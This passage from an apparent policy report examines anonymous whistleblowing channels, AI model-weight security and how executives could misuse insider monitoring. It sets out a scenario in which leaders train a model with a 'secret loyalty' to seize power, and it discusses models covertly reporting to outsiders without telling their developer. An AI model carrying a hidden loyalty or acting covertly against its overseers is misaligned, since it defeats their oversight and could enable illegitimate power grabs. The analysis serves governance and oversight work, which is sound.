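Most public attention went to a different clue, the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to each page. *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner* (Hackett, 2017) reports that outside experts decoded the printer's serial number and the date, 9 May, from scans of the original that The Intercept had published. The FBI's affidavit does not mention the dots, and Hackett considered the traces on Winner's work computers far more damaging.

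The Intercept admitted that its practices had fallen short "at several points in the editorial process". It also said that checking a document with the institution it came from carries some unavoidable risks. Winner pleaded guilty and received five years and three months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials* said the document revealed intelligence sources and methods.

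### SecureDrop, GlobaLeaks and Signal

SecureDrop is free software that news organisations use to receive documents from strangers. *Guide to SecureDrop* includes The Intercept among its case studies. The source connects through Tor Browser, which hides the connection's origin from the newsroom's server by relaying it through several other computers. The server encrypts whatever the source uploads, and the decryption key stays on equipment without an internet connection. According to SecureDrop, each news organisation owns its servers, so the authorities cannot secretly demand the data from an outside company. They have to demand it from the newsroom, which can fight the order.

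SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that the source's computer has no malware. Monitoring software on a work laptop could have the same effect, because software that records the screen captures a message before it is encrypted. An employer can also often tell that a device on its network has connected to Tor, though not what the device sent.

In February 2026 two security experts spent about three weeks examining the SecureDrop application that journalists use to read submissions. X41's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* lists one problem of medium severity and three of low severity. The most serious would let an attacker read or change data after taking over one component, but the auditors thought this would be very difficult. The result is reassuring about the newsroom's side, but it doesn't show whether the source's laptop is secure.

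GlobaLeaks is similar free software that any organisation can run, including a regulator, a campaign group or the employer. It gives the whistleblower a receipt number, which they can use to return to the conversation without giving a name. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the report, but the people who run the channel decide who receives it. If the recipients include the manager accused in the report, the whistleblower may be in trouble even if the software works correctly.

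Signal's operator cannot read users' messages and keeps very little data about who talks to whom. Signal offers privacy more than anonymity, because the two people usually know each other. Their phones also keep the messages until someone deletes them. OpenAI's security team reportedly read the company's researchers' Signal chats by asking them to unlock their phones.

All three tools protect a message after someone has written it. Suppose a researcher opens a falsified test report at work and describes it to a newspaper through SecureDrop from home that evening. The newspaper may never learn who she is, but her employer's access log still lists her among the people who opened the file. Her safety depends mostly on how many other people are on that list. Winner could have avoided sending creased pages by using SecureDrop, but the NSA would still have had its list of six people.

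### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting channel at its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Blueprint for Free Speech, which supports whistleblowers, called it the first specialised channel of its kind in the world. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). They can stay anonymous, attach documents and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox.

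The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the case is within its powers. It should report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. It also promises certified encryption and limits on which of its staff can access reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says internal procedures protect whistleblowers' identities, but gives no usage figures or results from an outside audit. An employee deciding whether to trust the tool therefore has little evidence beyond the Commission's reputation.

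The office also runs a public complaints form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which is easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. The complaints form requires a name and contact details.

Staff in the United States can use the anonymous tool because the office oversees AI products sold in the EU. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that the office cannot protect them from retaliation. Anonymity is therefore the main protection the tool offers a researcher in San Francisco. If the office then asks her employer about an incident that only six people knew of, the employer may work out from the question that she reported it.

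### Advice and legal support for AI staff

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who have noticed something odd and first want to know whether it is serious. The insider sends a question through an anonymous, encrypted tool, AIWI finds independent experts, and their answers come back the same way. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the experts must commit to confidentiality before they see the question.

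The service tries to avoid handling secrets. AIWI gives the invented example of Tom, whose company does not publish the tests it runs on its models. He asks whether a lab should publish such tests, without saying that his own does not. AIWI promises to take no action without the insider's consent and to delete all conversation data after 21 days of inactivity. Deletion leaves less for a court to demand, but it could also remove the insider's proof that they raised the concern on a particular date.

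If the answers are worrying, AIWI refers the person to organisations whose lawyers can receive confidential information under legal privilege. AIWI also lists funds that pay AI whistleblowers' legal costs. One, run by the legal group LASST, offers free advice as well as grants. The funds choose their cases, so a person deciding whether to report can't count on the money.

The nonprofit Psst tries to spare people from coming forward alone. An insider can speak to one of its lawyers immediately or leave information in an encrypted "safe" and wait. If someone else deposits a matching concern, Psst's lawyers ask each person whether they want advice about acting together, according to AIWI. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, presents Psst as a response to the higher risks that employers' AI tools and surveillance now pose to sources.

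The safe is less useful when very few people know the secret. Suppose each insider independently has a 30% chance of depositing what they know. If five people know, someone who has made a deposit has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of the other four does too. If only two know, the chance is 30%. Waiting for a match also takes time, and there may be little of it if the danger is a model the company is about to release.

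### Clues in the report itself

A whistleblower who uses a secure channel from a private device can still give herself away through what she writes. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, illustrate this with Jane Doe, an invented employee who sees her manager, John Smith, pour a toxic resin into a sink. They compare three ways of reporting it:

1. The first version gives Smith's name, the date, the room and the chemical.
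2. The second says that "after our group meeting" on the fourth Tuesday of January, the head of the group poured a toxin into the sink.
3. The third says that somebody poured a liquid into a receptacle on some date.

The second version contains no names but is more dangerous for Doe than the first. The word "our" shows that the writer is one of the five people in the group, and key-card records could confirm who was there. If only Doe stayed behind after the meeting, the word "after" identifies her. The third version protects her well but contains nothing an investigator could follow up.

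Timing can narrow the search further. If 40 people opened a file during the year but only three opened it in the week before an article appeared, investigators will probably start with those three. The source may not be among them, since a source can wait months before speaking.

Wording can reveal a writer's job as well as their style. Staufer and colleagues marked "DOJ Tax" as a clue in a US tax investigator's testimony because it is not an official abbreviation. People who work with an office every day tend to have their own name for it.

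### Software that removes the clues

Staufer and colleagues built a tool that marks risky words in a draft and lets the user adjust the markings. It then deletes the risky words or replaces them with vaguer ones, and a language model rewrites the result in a neutral style. The tool can run on the user's own computer, so the draft doesn't have to pass through a company's chatbot.

They tested the tool on film reviews by 62 people. Software identified the right author 98.81% of the time before the rewriting, and 31.22% of the time after rewriting at the strongest setting. That is a large improvement, but still well above the 1.6% expected from random guessing. According to the paper's summary, the tool also preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, on a standard measure of similarity. That figure comes from a milder setting, so a user could not have had both results at once.

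The tool did worse on facts. In 127 human rights cases, it removed 93% of the indirect clues but only 53% of direct identifiers such as names and case numbers. Sometimes the language model put a name back with a slightly different spelling. It also invented dates in about a fifth of the rewritten cases, and in nearly 5% it named people who were not in the original. In a real report, an invented name could lead to an investigation of an innocent person.

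In the tax investigator's testimony, the tool replaced "DOJ Tax" with "proper noun", which removed the office that had allegedly dropped the charges. It also turned "gray hairs" into "grey body covering". The tool's language models were small by today's standards, and newer ones would probably write better English. The user would still have to explain which details are dangerous, because only someone inside the organisation knows who was at a particular meeting.

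Later research gives little reason to rely on automatic cleaning alone. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's commercial Azure tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. Zhang and Zhang proposed an AI agent that explains which features point to an author and suggests targeted changes, which seems more useful than rewriting everything. For well-known writers, even a good rewrite may not help much. Desai and colleagues tested 34 stories by authors whom Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. The model identified who wrote 32 of them before rewriting, and 27.5 on average afterwards.

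A human adviser may achieve more with less effort. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German support organisation, confirmed to Staufer and colleagues that testimonies often include unnecessary personal details. An adviser can suggest cutting details, such as the writer's sleepless nights, whose removal doesn't weaken the allegation.

### Anonymity and credibility

The details that identify a whistleblower are often the ones that make a report believable. A regulator can check a date, a file name or an account of who was in the room, but a general claim that "safety tests are unreliable" contains nothing specific to check. Original documents are even more convincing, but they may carry marks that identify the copy.

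A secure inbox eases this conflict because the recipient can ask the source questions without learning their name. The EU's tool allows such an exchange of messages, but Barclays had no way to question whoever wrote its anonymous letter. Another compromise is confidentiality, in which the source reveals their identity to a lawyer or journalist who promises to keep it secret. That person can then judge the source's experience and motives, but the source depends on that person's discretion and legal protection.

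A complaint from several employees is harder to dismiss as a grudge. Trapp writes in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that more than 70% of whistleblower complaints end in dismissal or withdrawal without action, and argues that someone who reports alone is easy to discredit. The figure doesn't show that joint reports do better, since some of the complaints were presumably weak. Involving colleagues also lets more people know who is complaining.

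In the decision model, adding detail raises both *p*, the chance that the report works, and *q*, the chance that the employer identifies the whistleblower. Suppose a vague report has *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.05, while a detailed one has *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5. With *V* = 100 and *C* = 60, as in the earlier example, the vague report is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the employee and the detailed one 40 − 30 = 10, so she would include the detail. If *C* rises to 90, the vague report is worth 0.5 and the detailed one −5, so she would send the vague report, which has a 95% chance of failing. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that better protection against retaliation could make reports more detailed as well as more common.

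## Security for AI model weights, and whether leaders could use it to hide a power grab

An employee can report only what she knows, and AI companies have good reason to limit what their staff can see. Anyone who copies the weights of a leading model can run it for their own purposes, and the company cannot take it back. Preventing such theft requires many of the tools that companies use to find leakers. The company's leaders control those tools, and they may be the people an employee needs to report.

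### Why stolen weights matter

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND treats the weights as the main thing to protect because a thief who had them could run the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

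A developer can refuse dangerous requests or close a customer's account, but it has no such control over a stolen copy of its model, which the thief can retrain to drop its safeguards.

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. The weights of leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, so copying them takes time and produces unusual network traffic. A model's architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it.

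### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
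| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two-person approval; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; no phones near the weights |
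| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company worried about its own staff therefore needs at least SL3. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

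The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed more about the highest, especially about measures that would slow work or harm a company's culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

### Measures against insiders and the records they create

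| Measure | What RAND suggests | Records about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A security file on each employee, which grows with each screening |
| Few access rights | At most 100 people with access that limits how much data they can take out, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can copy the weights; no permanent access | Lists of who may open what, and requests for renewal |
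| Two-person approval | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve any full copy of the weights | Who asked, who agreed and possibly who objected |
| Logging | A record of every sensitive interaction, with automatic alerts and manual checks | A dated history of each person's work with the model |
| Restricted devices | Monitoring software on any device that joins the internal network; at SL4, no phones near the weights | Device and network activity, and entry records |

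RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has reason to open. Most employees would not know where the decoys were. RAND wants the company's monitoring of how employees use the weights to deter "nonaligned employees", so staff would know about the monitoring.

Colleagues would be another source of information. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a decent reason to train staff to report suspicions, but the figure doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way.

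At SL4, RAND recommends giving staff clear instructions for reporting illegitimate access to the weights, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. An employee who followed these instructions could still be discovered if the company was monitoring her while she prepared the report.

### What developers have adopted

Developers publish little about their insider security, partly because full details would help thieves. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage for its research models' weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety framework and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities.

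Practice may lag behind these documents. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that companies were increasingly confining weights to data centres, but that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its framework in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated on 8 July, provides for regular risk reports and external reviewers. According to Blockchain News, the company also set a goal of keeping comprehensive records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for insider threats. Such records could reveal an executive tampering with a model, or an engineer checking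 whether an executive had done so, and how they are used depends heavily on who reads the results.

Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that "sophisticated insiders" remain out of scope for the security standard it applied, because stopping them would take more investment than it had made so far. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes this admission and gives employees who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example. A company that cannot stop such insiders probably cannot stop its chief executive either.

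### What later proposals ask

Delaney and colleagues want developers to report regularly to regulators on insider threats, including how many people have each kind of access, how the company logs their activity and how many employees it has flagged as a concern. A regulator who saw the number of flagged staff jump, or one access group shrink to five people, could ask why. But the company would write the report, and the regulator might not know enough to notice what was missing.

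They would keep this material confidential because it could help a malicious insider. They want reports because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. During such a period, employees may be the only people who could notice a problem with a model.

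*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of requirements for data centres at RAND's highest security level. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programmes, and government-led exercises in which US intelligence staff test companies' defences. They worry mainly that someone might secretly alter a model, which could do as much harm as stealing it.

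### How monitoring could help a power grab

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a state. An AI company's leaders could train a model with a "secret loyalty", so that it appeared to serve its users while working for the leaders. They could also cite security to demand sole access to the most capable systems. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who may expose the plot or refuse to take part. If AI does their work, fewer people are able to expose or refuse to join a coup.

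Executives are also harder to check than other insiders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for unaccountable leadership. All three frauds came to light, Theranos's partly because former employees spoke to a reporter and regulators, but such a list can only include frauds that were discovered.

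The forum post *Some reasons why the “ten people on the inside” might have massive trouble doing even cheap things* describes a "company-inside-the-company", a secret AI project known only to a small trusted group. The writer thinks leaders might set one up to prevent leaks or to seize power. Other employees would see much the same restrictions either way.

Insider monitoring could help to protect such a project. Suppose a chief executive and four colleagues want to give the company's next model a secret loyalty, and they control the security team. They might proceed as follows:

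1. They keep the work to themselves, and tell everyone else that security experts recommend limiting access. This assumes that five people can do the work. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but they expected it to become much easier once AI does most AI development.
2. They watch who gets curious. Logs show who asks for the training data or runs unusual tests on the model, and a decoy folder with the project's name would attract anyone who had heard rumours. This assumes that doubters leave traces in systems the five control, and that the five can tell a doubter from someone doing her job.
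3. They remove the doubters. If access expires regularly, as RAND recommends, they can simply decline to renew it. They could also search a doubter's records for a broken rule and dismiss her. This assumes that they act before she has evidence, and that managers and lawyers accept the explanation.
4. They rely on fear to keep everyone else quiet. This assumes that colleagues notice what happened to the doubter and are more frightened than angry.
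5. They keep the secret until exposure can no longer stop them. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a secretly loyal model passes its loyalty on to its successors, which eventually control military systems. This assumes that nobody talks or finds the loyalty first.

If each of these five assumptions independently had a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 8% (0.6⁵). The real figure could be higher, because leaders who control the security team probably also have a lot of influence over dismissals. And they may not need every step, since they would have no one to remove if no one became suspicious.

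There is no public evidence that the leaders of an AI company have done this. Jes Staley's search at Barclays shows that a chief executive can turn a security team against a critic, though the stakes were much smaller and the search failed.

### The people who do the watching

Monitoring staff takes people, who may learn the secret and report it, as one of the Tesla investigators did.

Leaders can reduce this risk by telling investigators very little. An analyst can find out who opened a file without knowing what is in it, and "suspected leak" is an ordinary reason for the request. Some risk remains because investigators can still object to the methods. At HP, Vincent Nye objected to how his colleagues were getting phone records, which he could judge without knowing anything about the board's quarrels.

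Leak investigations also fail often, as they did at the Supreme Court and Meta, but in those cases many people knew the leaked information. A leaker would be easier to find if only five people knew the secret, because investigators would start with five suspects.

But that list may not be much use. All five have good reason to open the project's files, so the logs cannot show which of them talked, and the secret is already out. Monitoring would help the plotters mostly before a disclosure, by warning them that a colleague is close to making one and by making each member of the group expect to be caught.

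### What happens when doubters leave

Dismissals attract attention. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, and within about a month members of Congress were asking the company to explain the decision.

A dismissal also leaves the employee with less to lose, because much of the harm in *C* has already happened. In the earlier example of heavy monitoring, she stayed silent because *pV* was 30 and *qC* was 36. If only half of the harm is still to come after her dismissal, *qC* falls to 18 and she reports.

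But she has also lost access to the evidence, and the company can call her disgruntled. If this halves her chance of success, *pV* is only 15 and she stays silent after all. Judging by this example, whose numbers are invented, plotters would do best to remove someone early, while she has only a vague suspicion. Moving her to another project would be safer for them than dismissing her, since it gives reporters and Congress nothing to ask about.

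### One disclosure may be enough

Plotters have to keep their plan secret every day, because a single successful whistleblower can expose it. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone exposes the plan. The chance that it stays secret for two years is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. If monitoring halves the monthly chance of exposure, the chance that the plan stays secret for two years rises to about 70%.

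Speed would help the plotters more. A plan that takes only six months has an 83% chance of staying secret without extra monitoring. If AI makes the technical work much faster, as Davidson and colleagues expect, staff will have less time to notice a problem and decide how to respond.

A disclosure can also fail if the company turns attention to the person who made it, as Tesla did with Martin Tripp. An employee who says that a model has a secret loyalty would also struggle to prove it, because the loyalty is designed to survive testing. If she has no training data or code to support her account, outsiders may not know whether to believe her. She might still persuade an auditor to investigate, which would worry the plotters if the auditor had enough access to check her claim.

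### Logs that record the plotters

Records used to identify a would-be whistleblower could also provide evidence against the people she suspects. Davidson and colleagues suggest that logs from researchers' computers, and from AI systems that help build models, could help auditors find a secret loyalty. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit. At SL4, a one-way hardware link would send the entries to a separate network.

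Leaders would therefore want an exemption. Davidson and colleagues think chief executives could demand access without monitoring, arguing that this makes them more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. The liability argument would be a plausible excuse, because a court can order a company to hand over its logs.

An exemption would leave a gap in the records, but only someone who can read the logs and knows what they should contain would notice it. An uneditable log that only the plotters read would not stop them at the time. Prosecutors could still use it to convict them later, which may deter leaders who are unsure of winning. Two-person approval has a similar weakness, since two plotters can approve each other's changes.

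Companies still need strong security, because without it a foreign government or a criminal group could steal the weights, and either might have its own plans for power. Intruders could also make a model secretly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues include strong security among their main defences, provided that it also binds senior executives. The blog Planned Obsolescence calls for controls, verified by an outside party, that would make it difficult for even a chief executive to retrain a model secretly.

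### If AI does the investigating

AI would weaken the objection that investigators would learn the secret, because a leader could use a chatbot to search messages and logs without telling anyone. The searches might still leave a record, because a chatbot needs written instructions, whereas Staley could have asked a security officer in person. To hide the searches, leaders would have to switch off the chatbot's logging or control who can read its records.

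An AI investigator might also refuse, or report the leader. Davidson and colleagues want companies to configure AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup, which they call "AI whistleblowing". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) uses "whistleblowing" to mean a model reporting information without telling its developer or the organisation that runs it. A company could announce in advance that its models will send coup alerts and still try to prevent covert reporting. But a security team that trains its models never to contact outsiders could easily end up preventing both.

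Leaders may not need to persuade an ordinary model to help them, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions, with few safeguards, for research and testing. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many people can use these versions, which would at least show whether the number was very small.

AI would do less to solve the problem of false alarms. Even the very accurate tool in the earlier example flagged about 50 innocent people. Leaders could not fire them all without drawing the attention they wanted to avoid, and they might not want to lose 50 useful researchers.

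If AI eventually does nearly all the research, few employees will know anything worth reporting, so leaders plotting a power grab will have much less reason to monitor them. The argument about monitoring therefore applies most strongly in the years before that, when leaders still need some engineers and can already use AI to watch them.

### Guarding weights and reading messages

The measures that protect weights best do little to stop a whistleblower. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 would let an approved researcher take 1 gigabyte of data a month out of the secure system. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. A falsified test report might be only one megabyte, and the researcher could copy it out in seconds.

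Two-person approval can help potential whistleblowers because it gives a second employee direct knowledge of a suspicious change. It works only if leaders cannot choose both approvers or bypass the rule.

Reading employees' messages carries much more risk. Messages show who has doubts and whom they have told, which a plotter would want to know. They are less useful for protecting weights, though they might reveal a planned theft or a foreign service recruiting an employee. At SL4, RAND recommends some monitoring of people with direct access to the weights, but most of its measures would work without anyone reading staff messages.

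Companies have a better reason to read messages when they want to protect ideas than when they want to protect weights. A later RAND report extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Unlike weights, these are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A valuable insight may fit into one sentence, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking. An article about a model's design led OpenAI to ask for researchers' private chats in 2026.

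Access logs for ordinary documents fall in between. They can show that a spy has been collecting designs, but they also identified Tripp. A log that covers only the weights would give leaders much less information about who had been reading test results or board papers.

Limits on access to weights can still exclude people who might find a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want a significant number of employees to know what their company's models can do, and auditors to be able to examine the models' internal workings. RAND acknowledges that popular software for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and so breaks RAND's SL3 rules. It suggests letting researchers do this work on an isolated network that they cannot copy anything from. That would cost more, so a company could save money by cutting off its interpretability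 researchers and giving security as the reason.

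## Checks on company leaders' use of monitoring and leak investigations

AI companies have begun to publish rules on who may copy a model's weights, but they publish much less about who may open a colleague's messages. Most of what outsiders know about access to messages comes from the companies' whistleblowing policies.

### Who investigates at OpenAI

The fullest public account of these checks is in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy mainly concerns reports of wrongdoing, but it lists "media leaks" as a form of misconduct, so it seems to cover leak investigations too. When someone makes a credible allegation, OpenAI first checks for conflicts of interest. Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security usually leads the investigation. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and then agrees any discipline with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI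 may notify the board's audit committee if the matter is serious, but it doesn't have to.

OpenAI's policy does not specify whether the chief executive can order a search alone, whose messages investigators may read, or who checks their work, though the company may have internal rules on this. The policy also names Global Security Investigations as a place to report misconduct, so an employee might take a complaint to the same people who look for leakers.

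Using "non-approved communication channels" also counts as misconduct, so an employee who moves a conversation off the company's systems to protect herself may be breaking this rule. It could cover the Signal chats of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, though OpenAI has not said it relied on the rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents for actions that break security or compliance rules. The model reads whole conversations, including what employees type. The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to object to monitoring the agents, but someone still has to decide who may search those conversations for other purposes.

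### Five whistleblowing policies compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. A company gets 0 wherever the Institute finds no information.

| Company | What it has published | Rating, July 2026 | How it protects a reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework only | 5.7 | Anonymous reports through an outside firm's system |
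| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Anonymous reports with technical protection, by its own account |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 5.4 | Says it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | Plans confidential or anonymous reports on AI risks |
| xAI | Nothing | 1.0 | Anonymous reports, with no technical protection specified |

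The order of the top three means little. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although the company's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no such process in the policy. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel out.

xAI's low rating is harder to explain away. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of the companies, xAI answered that its legal department oversees reports, that it sets no deadlines for handling them and that its policy names no specific forms of retaliation.

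One criterion directly relevant to the dismissals of 2026 is whether a company protects staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies as well as regulators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 10 on it, and OpenAI and Meta scored 0. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government authorities, but METR is not a government authority.

AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and found that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that before OpenAI revised the policy, its reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Compliance now coordinates reports, but AIWI could not tell how independent it is of executives, and the policy offers no appeal.

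Anthropic's channel had a different weakness when the company first published its policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the executive responsible for the safety framework, and reports about that executive went to the company's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic added reporting channels in a March 2026 update, but in its July rating the Institute still gave the company 0 for a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

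Meta told the Institute that reports under its planned AI protocol would eventually reach its Chief AI Officer, among others. The company's past conduct also gives reason to doubt its written policy. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

OpenAI's policy does not explicitly forbid investigators from working out who made a report. In the EU, OpenAI promises not to pass on the identity of someone who made a report, or clues to it, without consent. None of the Institute's 29 criteria directly covers attempts to identify such a person, so the ratings don't show whether any of the other companies forbids these attempts.

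Such a ban could matter a great deal, because an employer can hardly punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers at the SEC had first reported internally, and that people who reported internally first account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. If 75% of all SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, they would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't. This is only a rough estimate, since successful whistleblowers may not be typical.

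Some companies have resisted outside scrutiny of their policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies.

### Written grounds and two approvals

Suppose a news article reveals how a company's next model works, and the chief executive wants to find the source. Each of the rules below would change what the chief executive could do next, though no AI company is known to follow all of them.

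The simplest check is to require a written request before anyone opens a message. The request would describe what leaked, name the people whose records investigators want, set the dates to be searched and give a day on which permission ends. Investigators would start with the log of who opened the leaked file and could read messages only from people in that log. If they found evidence that someone had broken a different rule, they could not use it without a new request. This makes it harder for company leaders to search an unwelcome employee's files first and choose a reason for dismissal afterwards.

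A leader could cite "suspected theft of trade secrets" to justify almost any request, so someone has to be willing to refuse. Two people outside the chain of command under suspicion could decide on requests, such as the head of compliance and a non-executive director. Neither should report to the person making the request. A single phone call to compliance would have stopped the second search at Barclays.

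If two approvers would each accept an improper request 30% of the time, and they judge independently, both will accept it only 9% of the time. If both owe their jobs to the chief executive, they may well decide alike, and the figure rises towards 30%.

A chief executive could also declare an emergency to avoid waiting for approval. Some emergencies are real, so a workable rule would separate preserving evidence from reading it. Security staff could copy records and suspend an account's access to the weights immediately, without approval. They would need approval before reading messages, except in an emergency, when they could read them first and get approval within two days. Until then, they would keep their findings from the chief executive, who would otherwise still know the name of anyone identified if approval was refused.

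The delay from requiring approval would often be tolerable even when the suspect is a real spy. Almost two weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery of the recording device in its conference room and the announcement of an arrest, so one day spent on approval would probably have changed little. The risk to secrecy is slightly greater, because each approver is another person who could warn the suspect.

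### Records of the investigators' own searches

Requiring approval for searches does little if investigators can search without it. Their software could log who searched, which mailbox they opened, what terms they used and under which approval. A copy of the log would go immediately to someone outside the company, such as an auditor who answers to the board, over the kind of one-way link that RAND recommends for the most sensitive systems. Executives could then read the log but not alter it.

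Spot checks alone would usually miss the most dangerous case, an executive who needs only one improper search. If the auditor examines 10% of searches at random, that search has a 10% chance of being examined, while an executive behind 20 improper searches has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one examined. Software should therefore flag every search that lacks a matching approval, which is easy to do.

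A determined chief executive would bypass the logged system. HP's investigators bought phone records from subcontractors, and OpenAI's reportedly asked people to unlock their phones. The company could require approval for these methods too, but no software would detect it if someone used them without approval.

Company leaders could also get around these checks by replacing the security chief with a loyal successor, who might approve an unlogged tool or give an administrator access to the backups. The board could insist on approving any change of security chief and on hearing from the departing one in private. This would not prevent the replacement, but it would give directors a chance to ask why it happened.

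Because the log lists suspects, a spy who could read it would know when to flee. Few people should see recent entries, even inside the security team.

### Keeping protected reports out of a search

OpenAI's staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company, but a search of their messages could reveal that they had done so. To prevent that, a company could adapt Grassley's suggestion for federal agencies and have its search tool leave out messages to regulators, members of Congress, lawyers and its own hotline. It would also forbid investigators to search for terms such as "attorney general" or "whistleblower". If they found a protected report by accident, they would pass it to an outside lawyer and tell nobody else.

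The tool should not list what it left out, because a note that it skipped three messages to the SEC would expose the sender almost as much as the messages themselves.

This rule works best against accidental exposure and is fairly easy to get round deliberately. Investigators could search for the subject of a complaint, such as a particular safety test, and see who had been asking about it. The filter would also miss a regulator's private phone number or a report the employee wrote at home.

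Shielding messages to regulators and lawyers also gives a real spy a way to avoid detection, though a limited one if the filter accepts only verified addresses. Someone stealing designs for a competitor gains little by sending them to the SEC. Messages to lawyers are a bigger risk because a spy could use a dishonest lawyer to pass on information. An outside lawyer might therefore need the power to open those messages when there is good evidence of spying.

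Contacts with safety organisations such as METR are the hardest to classify. If the filter hides messages to METR from investigators, an employee could send METR secrets it has no permission to see. If investigators can read those messages, the company can find out which employees are telling auditors about problems.

### Review before a dismissal

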